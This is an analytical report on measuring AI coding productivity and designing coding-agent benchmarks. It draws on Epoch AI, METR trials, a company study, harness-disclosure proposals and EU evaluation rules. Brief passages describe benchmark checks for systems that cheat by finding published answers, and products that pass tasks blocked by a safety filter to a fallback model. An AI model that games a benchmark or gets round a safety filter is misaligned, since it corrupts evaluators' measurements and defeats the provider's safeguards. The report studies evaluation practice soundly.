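Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from the public Codex repository, covering April 2025 to June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's description, commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Each model then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would have needed to make the same change alone and without AI. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and divided it evenly over the days on which the author had committed code for that change. The effort in a "contributor-day" is the sum of one person's estimated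 hours for one day. The analysis covers 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a normal working day, so the growth in the last column suggests that AI was doing more of the work. Epoch AI's headline comparison is a rise from 2.0% to 8.2%, but the 2.0% represents two contributor-days. The rise from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 is steeper and based on more data.

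The estimates can't be checked against a ground truth. The three models agree closely on which changes are bigger, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size matters for a fixed threshold, because if the estimates are double the true values, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. Epoch AI found that more reasoning and better tools barely changed the estimates for 20 pull requests, but this shows only that the models are consistent.

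Commit dates are another problem. An engineer who works on a change for a week and commits it all on Friday appears to have done a week's work in one day. AI-written code may also be longer than a person's would have been, and the models might count the extra lines as extra work, although their prompt included a warning that line counts are a weak signal.

Even perfect estimates would overstate the gain, because without AI the engineers would have built other things. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a speed-up and shows that, under simplifying assumptions,

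$$\text{speed-up on old tasks} \le \text{gain in value} \le \text{speed-up on new tasks}$$

Old tasks are what people did before they had AI, and new tasks are what they do now. Suppose a document takes an hour to write, and AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. An engineer who spends half of a ten-hour day on each kind of work used to finish 5 documents and 1 pull request, and now finishes 5 of each. The old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 10, a speed-up of 1.67. The new day's work would take 30 hours without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 3. If the value of a day's work is $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$, it has risen by a factor of $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$.

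Epoch AI's method measures new tasks, so Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound on the time saved. The time actually saved can be far below that bound for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks".

### METR's trials with developers

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess what would have happened without AI. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The result became famous, but the tools tested are now well over a year out of date.

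METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) do not trust its results, for reasons they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither change is statistically significant.

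The spread of agents had made the experiment much harder to run. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

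A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI reduces the total time by 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it measures a reduction of 10%. (The gain in value might still be well below 67%, since without AI the developer might never have attempted the long tasks.)

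Measuring time had also become difficult. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the condition without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The experiment has no data on tasks that developers never submitted, so no reanalysis can measure AI's effect on them.

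METR has since tried a design that avoids most of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which every participant tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had a reason to refuse, because everyone had AI, and nobody could choose the task.

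The pilot measures the difference $D$ between two models with a skilled person in charge, which no ordinary benchmark does. It does not measure the gain over working without AI. It covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure, and METR published it as a lightly reviewed note.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical director announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

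The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain grew with accumulated use.

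The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Two methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

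The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not significant. This may be because a large existing codebase adds ways to fail, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

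The company's number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure would not detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

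Weaker review also makes a merged pull request a less reliable sign of good work, both at this company and in Epoch AI's study. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied hundreds of software companies, according to Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá*. After the companies adopted AI agents, they produced about 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks they completed did not change significantly. The average review took 49% longer.

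### Who or what gets the credit

Field evidence can settle whether a way of working is possible at a certain price, whether output rose after people adopted it, and where the new bottleneck is. It rarely shows which part of the workflow was responsible. Suppose the total gain $G$ is the product of separate gains from better models, better harnesses, a better-prepared codebase, more skilled people and a different choice of tasks:

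$$G = g_m \cdot g_h \cdot g_c \cdot g_p \cdot g_\tau$$

A company that compares this year's output with last year's observes only the overall gain, $G$. A 1.5-fold gain could come entirely from a better model, or from five improvements of about 8% each.

He and colleagues tried to isolate the models' contribution by estimating the effects of three Claude releases. They then repeated the analysis with an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the estimates probably reflected general growth. The company's logs don't record which model a developer used. The company also replaced Cursor with Claude Code during the study and changed its review rules.

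People's own impressions are not a reliable substitute for measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR studied the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and found that its models' benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the employees' answers very little weight because the two figures measure different things and because people had put little effort into answering. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that share. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent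 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

None of this evidence tests the claim that skilled developers get more from several models than from one. Neither Epoch AI nor He and colleagues recorded how many models a developer used on a task, and METR's pilot gave each participant a single model. The pilot's design could test the claim if half the participants worked with one model in one harness and the other half could combine any models and agents they liked. Both groups would have the same task, working time and token budget. Participants would already need experience with their setup, because most of the gain that He and colleagues measured took months of use to appear.

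## What a capability benchmark should include

Few published comparisons of coding systems give enough detail for readers to work out what caused a difference in score. Three papers from 2026 treat a score as a joint result of the model and the harness, but they propose different remedies.

### Three proposals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue against comparing models by their scores on long tasks unless the evaluators disclose the harness. They accept two kinds of comparison. In a locked-harness comparison, every model runs in the same harness, as in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which uses Terminus-2. In a factorial comparison, evaluators run every model in every harness, with at least two of each.

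Zhang and colleagues also claim that the harness often matters at least as much as the model when comparable leading models work on long tasks. They tested this with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no checks and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps and retried failed calls. The full one also had the model check its own work at every step and could return to an earlier state after an error.

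| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, the two quantities to compare are

$$HV(M) = \text{Var}_H\,[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \text{Var}_M\,[B(M,H)]$$

The variance between harnesses, averaged over the three models, is 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the variance between models averaged over the three harnesses (2.4).

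This ratio depends heavily on the models and harnesses chosen for the experiment. Zhang and colleagues chose models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other and deliberately left useful features out of the minimal harness, so the harness was almost bound to matter more. Dan and colleagues found the opposite on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the model mattered about nine times as much as the harness. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of one trial in 200. The experiment shows that a poor harness can lower a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, which is reason enough to disclose the harness.

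For disclosure, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions.

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) at Tessl, a London software company, would require every leaderboard entry to list its model, harness version, environment and dataset version. Each entry would also have to include at least one extra result in which something other than the model changes.

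A capability benchmark should replace tests derived from one reference solution with graders that accept any solution with the right behaviour. One option is a property test, which checks a rule that every correct output must satisfy. For example, a sorting function must return the same items it received, in sorted order, however the programmer wrote it. If a benchmark keeps a single reference solution, its builders should state which behaviours are required and which are incidental.

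Gorinova and colleagues also call for measurements of single components. If a system with a planner, a coder and a reviewer fails a task, the overall score doesn't show which one caused the failure. An evaluator could give the reviewer patches with known faults and count how many it catches. One such measure is the share of failing submissions that TeamBench's Verifiers approved. Gorinova and colleagues answer the objection that these tests cost too much by saying that even one component measure alongside the overall score is an improvement.

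Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, examined what researchers report at present. They reviewed 325 experiments in 146 peer-reviewed papers and recorded whether each of five "degrees of freedom" changed between the systems compared:

- the harness's own code
- the configuration that users add to it, such as instruction files and settings
- the model
- the tasks
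- who answers if the system asks a question

Researchers reported the exact version of every harness for only 15 of the 325 experiments, although harnesses change quickly. Five harnesses that Baltes and Treude mention had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. In 35 of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their settings, researchers never changed the harness without also changing something else. In 111 individual comparisons that changed several things, the researchers credited the result to their system as a whole.

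AI models did most of the annotation for this review. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol gave different answers in 8.5% of cases, and one of the authors settled the unresolved ones. The review covered only the papers, so some missing version numbers may be in the accompanying code.

Baltes and Treude point out that the Harness Card leaves out the harness version, the date and the cost. They propose that researchers agree on a fixed release of an open-source harness as a reference and test new features as separate extensions to it. Six of the 11 harnesses they assessed would qualify, including Codex, OpenCode and Pi. They plan to test five extensions in Pi. These can be combined in 32 ways, but 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each extension and each pair if interactions among three or more are negligible.

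Zhang and colleagues want to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, Gorinova and colleagues want developers to know which component to improve, and Baltes and Treude want results that can be combined across research groups. All three proposals would make the difference $D$ between two systems easier to interpret, but they would not establish frontier capability $F(B)$. None requires evaluators to search for the best system at a given budget, or to compare a combination of models with repeated attempts by one model at the same cost.

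### What the EU expects of developers

European rules come closer to requiring evaluation at the frontier. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The evaluations concern dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not the quality of coding products.

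Companies that sign the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk that testing understates what a model can do, for example by adapting its computing budget, harness, tools and prompts. They must put at least as much into elicitation as potential misusers could. They must also test the model the way they expect customers to use it, with equivalent harnesses and tool access. A company that plans to sell a model inside a product with web search and several agents could hardly meet this requirement by testing the model with a bare shell.

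The Code also requires enough money for long runs and reruns, and engineering time to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

It sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens, though, and defines no test for whether elicitation was good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these commitments with what developers report. It mentions flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These practices are useful, but they don't show how far a score is from the maximum.

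The Code only partly covers combinations of models. It lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk, and companies must consider what they know about how customers already use similar models. But each company evaluates its own model, so nobody is clearly responsible for testing a workflow that combines models from three companies.

Signing is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) states that companies may show compliance by other means and that the Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

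### A working attempt

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis already does much of what these proposals recommend. Each entry is a model in a particular harness with particular settings. Version 2.1, from November 2026, averages three benchmarks with equal weight (Artificial Analysis, *Coding Agent Index Methodology*).

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | changes open-source projects to a standard that maintainers would merge |
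| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | completes jobs at a command line |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | answers questions about how a codebase works |

Each system attempts every task three times, which makes 966 trials. Since the benchmarks have equal weight but different sizes, a single Terminal-Bench task can move the index by half a point and a FrontierCode task by a quarter. A third of the index measures how well a system explains code, so a system can rise in the ranking without writing better code.

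The index reports tokens, running time and cost per task. The cost is a standardised estimate that combines each system's token counts with current measurements of how much input the provider usually caches. The estimate doesn't cover infrastructure, engineering or human supervision, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench allow internet access, and Artificial Analysis checks for cheating afterwards. On Terminal-Bench, a judge model reads the full record of every passing trial. A system may install packages, read documentation and even search for the solution, but the trial scores zero if it finds the answer. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of trials that lost a pass for this reason. This is a practical alternative to blocking the network, but it depends on the judge detecting every copied answer.

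Some tasks involve security work, which providers often block. If a provider's safety filter stops a trial, Artificial Analysis retries it up to ten times and scores it zero if it is still blocked. Some products instead pass the blocked task to another model, and the result counts as usual. The index lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as fallback models of this kind. An entry under one model's name can therefore include work by another, which makes it a small multi-model system.

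The index can also show the cost per task of router models beside that of single models, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a router. A separate set of results compares harnesses running the same model, once with GLM-5.3-Flash and once with GPT-6 Luna. Neither is its maker's strongest model, and the effect of a harness depends on the model, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

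The index has three limitations as a measure of the frontier. It averages the three attempts, so it can't show what selecting among them would achieve. It doesn't test systems both with and without project guidance. It also doesn't equalise budgets, so when a multi-model system scores higher at a higher cost, readers can't tell whether a single model would have done better with the same money.

### Five conditions on the same tasks

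A benchmark could fill these gaps by running the same tasks under five conditions. The second, third and fourth each add something to the condition before, and the fifth replaces repetition with other models. The scores and costs below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Setup | Cost per trial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | one model with a shell and no network | $1.50 | 50% |
| Native | the same model in its maker's harness, with no network | $1.50 | 52% |
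| Equipped | Native plus web access, specialised tools and written project guidance | $1.50 | 58% |
| Repeated | three Equipped attempts, from which a selector chooses one | $5.25 | 65% |
| Combined | several models with the same tools and guidance | $5.25 | 67% |

With 200 tasks, five conditions and three runs of each task per condition, the benchmark has 3,000 trials. The first three conditions cost $900 each and the last two $3,150 each, for a total of $9,000, or $3 per trial on average.

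The tasks need solutions that nobody has published, so that systems can use the web without finding the answers, and graders that accept different correct solutions. They also need to be hard enough to leave room for measurable improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so improving the system could have added at most 0.6 points.

The single model should be the strongest one in the Combined pool. Evaluators can identify it using separate development tasks. If the pool contained a stronger model, the Combined system could score higher just by using that model for every task.

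Evaluators also use the development tasks to match the two systems' budgets. They run the Combined system on these tasks, measure its average cost, here $5.25, and give the single model as many attempts as that amount buys. Three attempts at $1.50 each leave $0.75 for selecting among them. Costs on the test tasks will differ somewhat, so the report has to state what each system actually cost. The builders of the two systems also need the same development tasks and about the same engineering time, since the effect of extra tuning could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of combining models.

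### What each subtraction measures

| Subtraction | Example | Effect it isolates | What it still mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native − Minimal | 2 points | the maker's harness | the harness's code, its built-in tools and any extra spending |
| Equipped − Native | 6 points | added tools and guidance | the tools, the guidance and the skill of whoever wrote it |
| Repeated − Equipped | 7 points | extra attempts | the larger budget and the quality of the selector |
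| Combined − Repeated | 2 points | several models instead of one, at the same cost | the different models and the way the workflow divides the work |

Here the best condition scored 17 points higher than Minimal, which is how much the usual kind of benchmark understated the best system tested. The true elicitation gap could be larger, because an untested system might do better.

Evaluators can separate some of the mixed effects without new trials. Suppose that on 70% of tasks, at least one of the three attempts in the Repeated condition succeeds. A perfect selector would then have gained 12 points over a single attempt, while the actual selector gained 7. The same attempts could also supply the Equipped score, which would save $900.

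Measuring other effects requires additional conditions. Evaluators could separate the effect of tools from that of guidance by adding a condition with the tools alone, for another $900. They could also run the same workflow with the single model in every role, for $3,150, to find out whether a Combined system benefits from using different models or only from how it divides the work. If that version scored 66%, half of the 2-point advantage would come from how the work is divided and half from using different models.

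The order in which features are added also matters. Guidance might help more in a minimal harness that lacks good search tools than in a native one, but this design measures its effect only in the native harness. A full factorial experiment would show such interactions, but with four on/off features it needs 16 conditions instead of five.

The design can also miss small effects. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, three runs on 200 tasks can reliably detect differences of at least about 4 points, so the Combined system's 2-point advantage in the example could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a true 2-point difference on these tasks would take about 13 runs of each system, at a total cost of $27,300.

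### Is it too expensive?

The assumed prices are realistic for short repository tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind the web framework, reports that 63 benchmark trials cost $75 with Claude Fable 5.1, $120 with Claude Opus 5 and $146 with Claude Fable 5, or $1.19 to $2.32 per trial. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used older models and a limit of 50 steps, cost $215.79 in total.

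Long tasks would cost far more. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ProgramBench cost $27 per task. At that price, the five-condition benchmark would cost about $146,000, not including the selector's work. Evaluators could use fewer long tasks to reduce the cost, but they would then detect only large effects.

Building the tasks would probably cost more than running them. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, 200 tasks would take over 8,000 hours, or over $800,000 at $100 an hour. Running five conditions instead of one would add about 1% to that cost. Evaluators also don't need to run every model in all five conditions. They could test twenty models in the Minimal condition for $18,000 and run only the best one in the other four.

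### Does it age too fast?

Benchmarks of this kind go out of date quickly. The Coding Agent Index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. In that time, Artificial Analysis switched the index's repository component from a subset of SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE and then to two versions of FrontierCode. Only the question-answering tasks stayed the same, but their grading changed several times.

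When the tasks change, scores from different editions cannot be compared directly, but differences between conditions within one edition remain valid for their date. Evaluators can link editions by running a few models on both the old and new tasks in the Minimal condition, whose harness need not change. The Combined condition goes out of date fastest because someone has to rebuild it whenever a better model appears, so its score is best read as a record of what was possible at the time, not as part of a trend.

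### Does it reward engineering over models?

The Combined score partly reflects the skill of the engineers who built the system, so it is unsuitable for ranking models. The Minimal condition provides a ranking in a common harness, and testing the models in a second harness can show whether the ranking depends on the choice of harness. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that improvements to a harness are real gains for users, but that comparisons of models have to isolate the model's contribution.

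Engineering that works only on the benchmark is a more serious problem, but separate development tasks and a private test set limit it. Evaluators could also ask two teams to build Combined systems independently from the same models. If one scored 67% and the other 59%, the 8-point difference between teams would be larger than the 2-point advantage over repeated attempts, and a third team might build a better system than either.

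### What every report should disclose

Researchers could report most of the items below with little extra work, since they already have the information when they run an experiment. The percentages come from the review by Baltes and Treude and show the share of experiments that reported each item, among those where it applied.

| What to disclose | Experiments that did |
|---|---|
| Version of every model, including selectors and fallback models | 73% |
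| Sampling and reasoning settings | 25% |
| Exact release of every harness | 5% |
| Tools the models could call | 24% |
| Added settings and guidance, in enough detail to recreate them | 32% |
| Task set and its version | 95% |
| Checks for contamination | 15% |
| Who answered the system's questions, if anyone | 8% |
| Variation between repeated trials | 29% |
| Enough detail to work out the cost in money | 19% |
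| Dates of the trials | 2% |
| Full record of every trial | 10% |
| Budget limits, number of attempts and rule for choosing among them | not counted |
| Number of refusals, timeouts and cases of cheating, with the scoring rule for each | not counted |
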